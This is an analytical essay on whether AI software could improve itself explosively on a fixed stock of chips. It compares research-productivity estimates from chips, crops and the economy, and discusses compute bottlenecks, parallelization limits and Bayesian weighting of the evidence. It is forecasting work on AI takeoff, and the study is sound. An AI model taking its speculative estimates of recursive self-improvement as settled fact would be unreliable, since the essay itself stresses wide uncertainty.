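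### When r = 1 is the threshold

The feedback threshold is r = 1 only if each doubling of A doubles the supply of research labour. If a doubling of A brings m doublings of research labour, effort is S = C · A^m, where C is the fixed stock of compute, and:

growth rate of A = θ · C^λ · A^(m·λ − β)

Progress accelerates if m · λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1/m. For corn, m is zero because bigger harvests don't contribute to the work of breeding better plants. For chips, m was close to zero because people did most of the research. Chip density could therefore grow at a steady 35% a year for four decades, even with an r of 5.

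TFP is a less obvious case, because a more productive country can afford more research. But Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, and in their model wages rise along with productivity. A country that becomes twice as productive has twice the research budget but pays each researcher twice as much, so it can hire only as many researchers as before. Its research effort depends on its population and on the share of output it spends on research. So m is zero here too, and while people did the research, there was no threshold to compare an r of 0.32 with.

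In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu define A so that m is 1 for AI software. In their model, the number of AI researchers is A times the compute available to run them, divided by the compute each one needed at the start.

Measurements of software efficiency often track something else, such as the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the finished model still needs as much compute to run, so the same chips can't run more copies of it. The discovery adds to research labour only if the developer uses the saved compute, for example to train a better model. If each doubling of training efficiency produced only half a doubling of research labour, r would have to exceed 2.

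Converting to research labour can also raise r. Davidson and Houlden's first two adjustments, which raise r from 1.4 to 2.8 and then to 4, are in effect changes of unit, because they add gains in ability that a measure of efficiency leaves out. Both adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement.

An error in the unit therefore makes a borrowed r too low if research labour doubles more often than the measured technology does, and too high if labour doubles less often. The chip figures and Davidson and Houlden's adjustments both suggest that the error could be about threefold.

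### Research budgets buy more than researchers

Bloom and colleagues point out that the "effective number of researchers" also includes spending on equipment and materials. When research effort on chips rose 18-fold, companies bought instruments and built laboratories as well as hiring staff. An r of 5 describes what happened when staff, equipment and laboratories grew together.

In the software feedback loop, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI research needs chips for experiments, so the effect of extra researchers depends on how well their thinking can replace experiments. They might design tests more carefully or learn more from small ones. But the value of some ideas may only become clear in a large, expensive training run.

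The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can substitute compute for labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu combine labour and compute into research effort using a standard formula with a constant σ and a weight γ on compute. They ask under what conditions software would grow explosively with a fixed stock of chips.

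| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | What it means for a borrowed r |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r must exceed 1, as before |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · λ > β | r must exceed 1/(1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | no r is high enough if β is positive |

If σ is 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour alone raises effort by only half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. This halves any r borrowed from elsewhere, from 5 to 2.5 for chips and from 0.32 to 0.16 for the economy. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for AI software already includes such a correction.

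With σ below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. Among the estimates for chips, crops and the economy, the only negative β is the doubtful one for cotton with crop protection included.

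But an elasticity just below 1 is very different from one near zero. The next table shows total research effort under their formula when labour grows and compute does not, with equal weights and effort starting at 1.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

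Suppose software had the same β as chips, 0.2, with λ = 1. Progress would accelerate as long as 1% more labour added more than 0.2% to research effort. At σ = 0.5, this would stop once labour had grown fourfold. At σ = 0.9, it would continue until labour had grown about 260,000-fold, by which point software would probably have reached some other limit. Whitfill and Wu's condition correctly separates growth with a ceiling from growth without one, but forecasting the next few years also requires knowing how far σ is below 1.

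More efficient software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of A doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the chips could run, research effort would double for any value of σ, and the threshold would return to r = 1. But if experiments had to stay close in scale to the most advanced models, their number wouldn't grow, because, as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms raise the effective scale of experiments and of the leading models equally.

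### Two estimates of how well labour replaces compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations covering staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. The standard error is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on how much uncertainty in the data it includes.

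They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

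The gap between the two estimates is hard to resolve with these data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so in their data research compute rises in proportion to training compute and the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate near zero depends on how staff numbers moved after accounting for training compute, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

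The standard error also understates the uncertainty in the estimate of 2.58. The estimate falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 (with a standard error of about 0.1) when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu's own condition rules out explosive growth for any positive β when the estimate is below 1, as 0.89 is, yet they call their alternative results qualitatively similar.

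The wage adjustment adds another error. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, a laboratory whose budget grows only as fast as wages has constant research effort. But if half the budget goes to compute and compute keeps getting cheaper, the laboratory can run more experiments every year. Any resulting progress looks like a return on unchanged effort, which makes r too high for a world in which compute stops growing. The error matters most for fields like AI, where equipment prices fall quickly.

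The mixture of inputs and the falling price of compute both bias a borrowed r upward. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, the correction is to multiply r by the labour share, which might halve it. If σ is well below 1, the correction grows as AI researchers multiply. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a borrowed r of 5 corrects to 2.5 at the start and to about 0.45 after labour has grown tenfold with compute fixed.

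### A surge instead of steady growth

Research effort in the economists' data mostly grew by a few per cent a year, and even at Intel it grew by 13.6% a year. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to increase research effort a hundredfold within months or years, which is far outside that range.

A steady record contains little information about such a surge. Bloom and colleagues observed in their talk that λ has no effect on statements such as "we have to double research every T years to maintain constant growth". The same is true of r. Such a statement and an estimate of r can both be right even if nobody knows what would happen if effort doubled overnight.

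Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 partly because research usually expands gradually. They suggest that duplicated work and a shortage of talent could lower λ in the short run. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier considered a λ above 1, because researchers can benefit from having more colleagues.

If λ is lower at every pace, a borrowed r hardly changes, because the estimate of β falls too. But if λ is lower only in the short run, the estimate of β from the long record stays the same, so r falls. Suppose that chips have a long-run λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, and that λ is 0.5 during a surge in effort. Ten times the effort then produces roughly three times as much progress instead of ten, and the r that applies to the surge is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, half the historical value of 5.

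There are good reasons to expect rapid growth in research effort to have different effects from slow growth. When effort doubles every ten years, most researchers can start from earlier published results, companies have time to build laboratories, and managers have time to find out which projects are failing. If the workforce grows a hundredfold in a year, most of the work happens before anyone has seen the results of the rest. AI systems doing research would avoid the shortage of talent, but they could still duplicate one another's work.

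### A ceiling on parallel research

Even a low λ implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. With λ = 0.5, for example, a 10,000-fold increase in effort still makes progress 100 times faster. Trammell (2026) rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it in that time, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

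Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever allows people or machines to divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, the amount of useful research is either the research inputs available or the amount that existing parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller.

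Sequential steps and the need to coordinate limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. Researchers also have to choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided perfectly, a hundred times as many researchers would finish it about nine times as fast, and an unlimited number only ten times as fast.

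The ceiling can rise as technology improves, so its effect on the feedback loop depends on how quickly it rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs, it doesn't matter, and the usual threshold applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the difficulty of finding ideas requires, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
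- If it rises only fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth then stays exponential.

In a simple version of the model, the ceiling doubles q times for each doubling of A. Once the ceiling limits research, effort is proportional to A^q, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(q·λ − β). The effective r is then q times the borrowed r, and growth accelerates if the effective r is above 1. A borrowed r of 5 therefore requires a q above 0.2 for acceleration, while a borrowed r of 1.2 requires a q above 0.83.

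Historical data are of little use for estimating q. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, so the economists' series would come from periods when the ceiling had no effect. In his model, a high historical r is therefore necessary for an explosion, but no longer sufficient. Software that improves itself on fixed inputs will not take off if technology has grown more slowly than research effort, and even if technology has grown faster, whether the software takes off depends on the ceiling.

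Automation could raise that ceiling considerably. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. More intelligent AI systems could also choose better research directions, which would speed up progress without adding researchers. But copies of the same model currently tend to have the same biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that forecasts of its timing leave out a quantity that hardly anyone has studied.

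He proposes measuring it directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and a fixed period to work on it. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. The economists' data series are too smooth to separate the two.

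If short-run λ is lower or the ceiling binds, a borrowed r is too high. Halving λ halves r, and a ceiling that barely rises could bring any r below 1. If AI researchers coordinate much better than people do, the borrowed r could instead be too low, though a starting figure with λ equal to 1 already assumes no duplication.

Even the estimate for chips could fall below the threshold if several of these conditions failed together. If labour has half the weight in research and σ is 1, an r of 5 becomes 2.5. If λ during a surge is also half its long-run value, r then falls to 1.25. If each doubling of the measured technology brings only half a doubling of research labour, r falls further to about 0.6. The economy's r of 0.32 would need a large upward correction to reach the threshold, and of the three conditions only the unit of output could easily produce one.

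## Is AI software likely to run out of improvements faster or slower than these fields?

A forecaster who borrows a value of β for AI software could take 0.2 from chips or more than 3 from crops and the whole economy. Choosing between them means judging how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Several popular arguments on this question are instead about how fast software improves, but a field can improve quickly even as further improvements rapidly get harder to find.

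### Fast progress and mild fishing out

Of all the fields the economists studied, chips improved fastest and had by far the lowest β. AI software improves faster still. Chip density took two years to double, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If fields that improve faster have a lower β, AI software should have a lower β than any of the fields studied.

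But fast progress goes with a low β largely because of how β is calculated. With steady growth and λ = 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. In the economists' data, effort mostly grew by 2% to 8% a year, while the technologies grew by about 1% to 35%. Most of the differences in β therefore come from how fast the technologies grew, and the fastest-growing one was almost certain to have the lowest β.

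AI doesn't fit this pattern because its research effort has also grown very fast, with staff at leading companies more than doubling each year. Chip density grew about five times as fast as chip research. On Tadepalli's figures, AI software efficiency has grown only slightly faster than AI research. Even if Epoch AI's tenfold guess is right, efficiency has grown less than three times as fast as research. Rapid progress is therefore much weaker evidence of mild fishing out in AI software than it was in chips.

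### Quick tests and cheap copies

AI researchers also don't have to wait for growing seasons, clinical trials or new factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that improvements made after training take much less time. New chip technology needs many months to reach large-scale production, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Software improvements are also easy to copy. An AI company can use a better training method in its next run, while a seed company has to grow and sell a new variety before yields rise.

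These advantages raise θ, the constant that sets the overall pace of progress. If every experiment took a tenth of the time, software might improve ten times as fast at any given level of A, but doubling A would still multiply the growth rate by 2^(−β). Waiting time and fishing out also appear to be separate in the sector record. Chipmakers waited years for factories but had the mildest fishing out, while plant breeders could run a trial every season but had some of the steepest.

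The speed of testing affects β only if it changes as the technology advances. In AI, tests may be getting more expensive. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and said that many changes look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. A company therefore has to confirm a promising idea in a large training run, much as a drug company confirms a drug in the last phase of a clinical trial. These runs cost more as the leading models grow.

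### A young field and new paradigms

The available figures suggest that AI software is not in an early phase of rising research productivity like the one cancer research had for about a decade before its productivity fell. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. If progress stays steady while research effort more than doubles every year, research productivity falls by more than half every year.

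Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up recently. But going from a threefold to a tenfold improvement each year only doubles the growth rate, and about one year of staff growth would offset that. Progress in AI software would have to be accelerating much more sharply to resemble cancer research in the early 1980s.

New paradigms are a better reason to expect that ideas will get only mildly harder to find. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct how language models became more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In logarithmic terms, 72% of the gains they could account for came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies most current language models. Most of the smaller changes they tested each made training less than twice as efficient. Someone looking only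 at those smaller changes would have concluded that the field was nearly exhausted.

Another shift came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this approach was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models cost more to run.

The chip record already includes the benefit of new paradigms. Over four decades, chipmakers replaced one manufacturing method after another, and the β of 0.2 is an average over all of them. A forecaster who starts from the chip figure therefore can't use the prospect of new paradigms in AI as a reason to lower it further. For the chip figure to apply to software, new paradigms would have to arrive at least as often as they did in chips, relative to the research spent on finding them, and one or two examples are too few to estimate that rate.

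### Gains that come only once

Some of the best-known improvements in AI software corrected mistakes, and Tadepalli gives two examples. Researchers removed duplicated text from web training data, so that models stopped using compute on the same passages. They also corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Guidance from 2020 had led developers to build models that were too large for their data, and a 2022 study showed that size and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023, but a developer who has already made it can't gain from it again.

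Each discovery can be made only once, in chips as much as in software. A list of one-time gains would show that ideas are quickly getting harder to find only if researchers had stopped finding new gains of similar size.

Better data is the most important case. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed training budget, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, and switching to 2025 methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. But most of the newer datasets were selections from the same web archive. Patel and Han call this "consumption of a finite stock", since nobody can filter a fixed collection indefinitely. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

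Developers can create other kinds of data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that data for later stages of training, such as automatically marked practice tasks, may be easier to expand and automate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an AI feedback loop without stopping its acceleration. If that is right, data shortages will make software improvements somewhat harder to find but won't impose a hard limit soon.

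Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a different limit, which is that the company with the best model has no better model to learn from. It can still improve small models very quickly. Epoch AI describes an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using about 3% of the compute.

Improvements also overlap. Patel and Han found separate gains from data and methods that multiply to about 44x, but using both together gave only about 15x. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in model design, where the separate gains from the changes they tested multiply to 21.7x, but the combined gain was 7.9x. Multiplying the benefits of individual discoveries therefore overstates a field's total progress, and some untried ideas will probably fix problems that earlier ones have already fixed.

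Individual algorithms have ceilings as well. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip, which is 50% efficient and so can improve by at most a factor of two. They also show how one unimproved part can hold back the rest. If two necessary processes both use compute, then:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each use 50 units of compute. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if that process needed no compute, the factor would only reach 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of the work much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the remaining parts.

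### Gains that depend on growing compute

Epoch AI observed in 2024 that hardware and software had improved similarly fast, possibly because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If software progress depended on that growth, we could infer little from its past speed about what would happen when AI improves software on a fixed stock of chips.

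Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute at a lower accuracy target and 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

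Software as a whole became an estimated 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improved efficiency more at larger scales. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 over the 11 years, or about 9% a year, which is a quarter of the growth rate of chip density.

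The 88% can't all be credited to growing compute, because researchers had to invent the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was already worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Later growth in compute multiplied that value by less than five. With compute fixed, a comparable invention would still bring a large gain, but the gain would not keep growing afterwards.

Scale also affects measurements of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers of the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a simpler Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as the simpler one. A forecaster who used the LSTM comparison to calculate β would get too low a value, because it would credit researchers with progress that came from buying more chips. Transistor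 counts don't have this problem, because they aren't measured relative to an older chip design.

The main weakness of these results is how far they were extrapolated. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 computing operations, but the results were extrapolated to as many as 10^23, more than a million times as many. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gains when they varied the measured difference between the designs by 25% either way. They did not test data experimentally, and they left out reinforcement learning and other training methods that became important after 2023.

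Other evidence shows that software can improve without more compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a combined gain of 57% a year at a fixed small compute budget, faster than the growth of chip density. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the most important advances tended to depend on compute and did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every scale tested. These studies do not settle the matter, because the people who developed the methods and datasets had access to more compute every year, and may have needed it to discover even the methods that work on a small compute budget.

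Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which C is an AI system's capability and T is its training compute:

C = min(A, T) · T

Let T be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 200, adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithm. If real software worked like this, β could look mild for decades while compute grew, but progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing.

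They also offer a more optimistic explanation for the same history. Companies expected to have much more compute each year, so they looked mainly for algorithms that would work well at larger scales. If compute stopped growing, researchers would turn to methods that get more from the chips they have. We can't tell from past data how many such methods exist, because hardly anyone was looking for them. Epoch AI suspects they are hard to find, which is partly why it now considers an explosion driven by software alone less likely than it once did, though still possible.

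### How far away the limits are

A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. As software approached that limit, r would have to fall towards zero. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit about 13 tenfold improvements away.

Davidson and colleagues use a comparison with the human brain to estimate that AI software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI first matches top human experts. They assume that the first such AI will take 10^29 computing operations to train. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would take five orders of magnitude of improvement. They then estimate, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become another seven orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. If the first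 such AI instead took 10^27 operations to train, the gap to human efficiency would be only three orders of magnitude.

On the same measure, they estimate that chip technology has about two tenfold improvements left within the current way of making chips, and about six before it reaches Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use. Software therefore seems to have more room to improve than chips do.

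But progress towards a distant limit can still require a lot of research. With λ = 1, a tenfold improvement eventually requires 10^β times as much cumulative research. That is 1.6 times as much if β is 0.2, ten times as much if β is 1, and a thousand times as much if β is 3. The whole economy has a β of about 3, even though it has no known limit nearby. At that value, AI software could require too much research to keep improving after one or two tenfold improvements, even if there were room for 12. The estimated limits mainly rule out the worry that AI software is about to reach a physical barrier.

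### The apple-picking model

All the forecasts so far describe software with a single number, A, so a given level of efficiency is equally hard to improve no matter who reached it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though they pick slowly. An AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach above a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

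apples left = h · e^(−(human work + agent work)) + (1 − h) · e^(−human work)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ). Each kind of work is measured as the spending on it multiplied by how quickly it finds apples. Agent work appears only in the first term because agents can't pick the high apples.

Suppose the robot can reach the lowest fifth of the apples, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and the share left on the tree falls from 50% to 40%. People would have needed about a third of all their past effort to lower it that much. A second robot with the same reach would find nothing to pick, yet an ordinary growth model would count two robots as twice the research effort.

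Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could improve well-studied algorithms by as much as a skilled professional could in about a week, though they say about a month elsewhere in the same essay. After that much improvement, progress stalled until a better model or supporting software arrived.

Their evidence includes a public contest to train a small language model, equivalent to GPT-2, as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes by early 2026. One human invention, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two of the improvements made with AI cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, mostly by applying standard programming techniques. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped,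 for a combined improvement of about 11%.

Improvements also got harder for the contest's human contestants to find. The first sixfold speed-up took about six months, and the next fivefold took well over a year. β would be about 0.6 if the contestants' total effort stayed constant, and higher if more people joined over time. However, the contest covers one small, fixed problem, and the contestants had no chance to start over with a new kind of model.

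In the model, agents are robots picking apples, and they don't make the remaining work harder for people. The same human effort still removes the same proportion of the remaining apples, because people were always picking at every height. The return to running more agents of the same generation drops sharply, and progress then depends on how much taller the next generation is. Cunningham and Shetty assume that robots grow by eating the apples already picked. This growth can continue without human help if apples are dense enough just above the robots' current reach, but a thin patch would stall it, even if plenty of apples hung higher up.

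How well AI can automate AI research may depend on the kind of work. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well where tests are cheap, such as improving prompts, and worse at designing the main training process, where testing an idea at scale is expensive. Nathan Lambert, in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), argues that data research relies on intuition and luck, and describes a small set of instructions that unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning. Patel and Han report the opposite view from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks automated researchers could have found many past improvements in data simply by testing different datasets. If Greenblatt is right, AI could automate work on data, which has been the largest source of recent gains at small scale.

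The estimate of a week or a month describes agents that newer ones have already replaced. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to its internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very low, but a company would be unlikely to increase it that much if its agents had run out of useful work. The model's point that β may depend on who does the research still holds. A value estimated from human researchers would be too low for agents that have already made all the improvements they can, and could be too high for a new generation of agents.

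### Why chips have such a long record

Chips have a long, detailed record partly because they kept improving. Companies kept funding research, journalists and economists kept writing about Moore's law, and transistors remained a natural thing to count. If density had stopped rising in 1985, few people would now use chips as a model for AI. The choice of measure also favours whatever kept improving. Processor clock speeds rose quickly for decades but levelled off in the mid-2000s, and a study based on them would have found that ideas were getting harder to find much faster.

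An invented example shows how much this could matter. Imagine 100 technologies, of which 10 have mild fishing out and 90 have steep fishing out. All 10 of the mild ones improve rapidly for their first decade, and 18 of the steep ones do too because of a run of early discoveries. After 40 years, only the 10 mild ones are still improving rapidly. So a technology that is still improving rapidly after 40 years is certain to have mild fishing out, but one that has improved rapidly for its first 10 years has only a 36% chance of it (10 out of 28).

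Chips have improved rapidly for decades, whereas modern AI systems based on large neural networks have done so only since about 2012. Using chips as the comparison therefore assumes that AI software will also sustain rapid improvement for decades.

This selection bias mainly affects the use of chips as a template for other fast-moving technologies. It doesn't undermine the evidence from every sector. Crops and medicine also have long records, despite steep declines in research productivity, because people kept paying for food and health research.

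### Which field AI software most resembles

The table compares the fields on four traits that might affect how quickly improvements run out.

| Trait | AI software | Chips | Crops | Drugs | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to test an idea | Minutes to months | Months, or years if it needs a new factory | At least one growing season | Years of clinical trials | Varies by industry |
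| Physical limits | About 12 tenfold improvements away, very uncertain | 2 to 6 tenfold improvements away | Sunlight, water and the plant itself | Human biology | No single limit |
| Breadth of the field | Several linked parts, from data to chip-level code | Many techniques serving one main measure | One species at a time | Many separate diseases | Every industry |
| Complementary inputs | Compute, growing four- to fivefold a year | Factories, equipment and a fast-growing market | Fertiliser and machinery, on a fixed area of land | Laboratories and trial patients | Machinery, buildings and education |

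None of these traits predicts β reliably across the fields. Chips and crops both take a long time to test but have very different values of β. The economy is broad and far from any ceiling, yet its β is high. With so few fields to compare, a forecaster can't calculate software's β from its traits and has to judge which similarities matter.

Of these fields, chips are the most similar to AI software. Engineers design both and can measure the results precisely. Both were far from their physical limits when rapid progress began, and companies expanded research on both because improvements were useful almost everywhere. Crops are a poor match on most of these points, since breeders work with living plants whose yields can't rise a thousandfold. The whole economy is also a poor match because it includes many industries, such as construction and personal care, whose slow progress has little to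 do with algorithms.

AI software differs most from chips in research effort, because AI has needed far more growth in research than chips did to achieve its gains. AI development also partly resembles drug development, because ideas that pass early tests can fail in a large, expensive training run. For these reasons, AI software will probably run out of improvements faster than chips did, but more slowly than crops or the economy as a whole.

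That ranking assumes that compute keeps growing. Chipmakers never had to keep doubling density with a fixed set of factories and equipment, so their record doesn't show how they would have done. In this respect crops are the better comparison, because breeders have always had to get more from the same acre. AI researchers face a similar limit in forecasts where AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, and a β taken from the chip industry is most likely to be too low in those forecasts.

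## How much weight should the record of other fields get?

Most direct estimates of r for AI software are close to 1, while estimates for other fields range from well below 1 to 5. A forecaster can combine the two with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to more precise evidence. The calculation below uses round inputs to illustrate when the economists' data would change a forecast. Its results are not best estimates of r.

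### A worked example

We can treat four values from the economists' record as random draws from all fields of technology: 0.32 for the American economy, 0.2 for crops, 0.9 for firms and 5 for chips. Because r is a ratio, we average the values on a log scale, where doubling r counts as much as halving it. This gives a centre of 0.73. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms, or "log spread", is 1.43. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of fields should have an r within a factor of 4.2 of the centre, and a new field has about a 41% chance of an r above 1.

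That is the prior. Now suppose that a direct study of AI software gives an r of 1.25, the value Davidson used in his takeoff model. With s₀ as the log spread of the prior and s₁ as that of the direct estimate, the combined estimate is:

w = s₁² / (s₀² + s₁²)

ln(combined r) = w · ln(0.73) + (1 − w) · ln(1.25)

Here w is the weight on the prior from other fields. If the direct estimate is fairly precise, with a log spread of 0.6, w is 15% and the combined r is 1.15. The prior then matters little, lowering the chance that r exceeds 1 from 65% to 60%. If the direct estimate is vague, with a log spread of 1.5, w is 53% and the combined r is 0.94. The prior then moves the central estimate below the feedback threshold of 1, though the chance that r exceeds 1 falls only from 56% to 48%. The central estimate crosses the threshold at a log spread of about 1.2, when the direct estimate could easily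 be wrong by a factor of three.

Four draws are very few, and these four overlap, since farms and chipmakers are both part of the American economy. The result also depends heavily on chips. Without them, the centre falls to 0.39, the log spread falls to 0.77, and the chance of an r above 1 falls from 41% to 11%.

The calculation also depends on the units used to measure progress. Using TFP for both chips and agriculture changes their values to 2.5 and 0.45. The centre hardly moves, but the log spread shrinks to 0.91, which gives the prior more weight.

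### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster can weight the four fields differently. Choosing the comparison group, which statisticians call the "reference class", means judging which fields AI software resembles. The next table repeats the calculation for two narrower classes. A spread can't be calculated from a single field, so every row uses a spread of 1.43. This assumes that AI software could differ from the fields most like it about as much as the four fields differ from one another.

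| Fields in the reference class | Centre of the prior | Chance that r > 1 on the prior alone | Combined r, precise direct estimate | Combined r, vague direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.73 | 41% | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Chips only | 5 | 87% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Economy and crops | 0.25 | 17% | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The choice of reference class matters more when the direct estimate of r is imprecise. It can then change the combined r almost fivefold, and the chance that r exceeds 1 ranges from 28% to 82%. When the direct estimate is precise, the combined r stays between 0.98 and 1.5 across the reference classes.

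Calculating the spread from the economy and crops alone would be a mistake. Their values are so close that the log spread would be only 0.33, and the prior would then pull even the precise direct estimate down to 0.37. Two similar values are no evidence that fields rarely differ, and the value for chips is very different.

AI software resembles chips in more ways than it resembles crops, but crops are the better comparison when compute is fixed. A forecaster who accepts both points might give half the weight to chips and the other half to the economy and crops together. The centre of the prior is then 1.1, so close to the direct estimate of 1.25 that combining the two barely changes that estimate.

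### How precise the direct evidence is

The most useful direct estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, whose central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals, which are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models (entirely above the threshold), 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The log spreads of these intervals are between 0.32 and 0.60. Tadepalli's interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, has a log spread of 0.44. If these intervals are taken at face value, the direct evidence is fairly precise and the other fields deserve a weight of only 5% to 15%.

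But these intervals are reliable only if the data measure the right things, which Ho and Whitfill doubt. They used publications in each subfield to measure research effort, but language models also rely on ideas from other subfields. For example, residual connections, which route signals past layers of a network, came largely from computer vision. Counting only language research leaves out the work behind such ideas, while counting all of computer vision adds a lot of work unrelated to language models.

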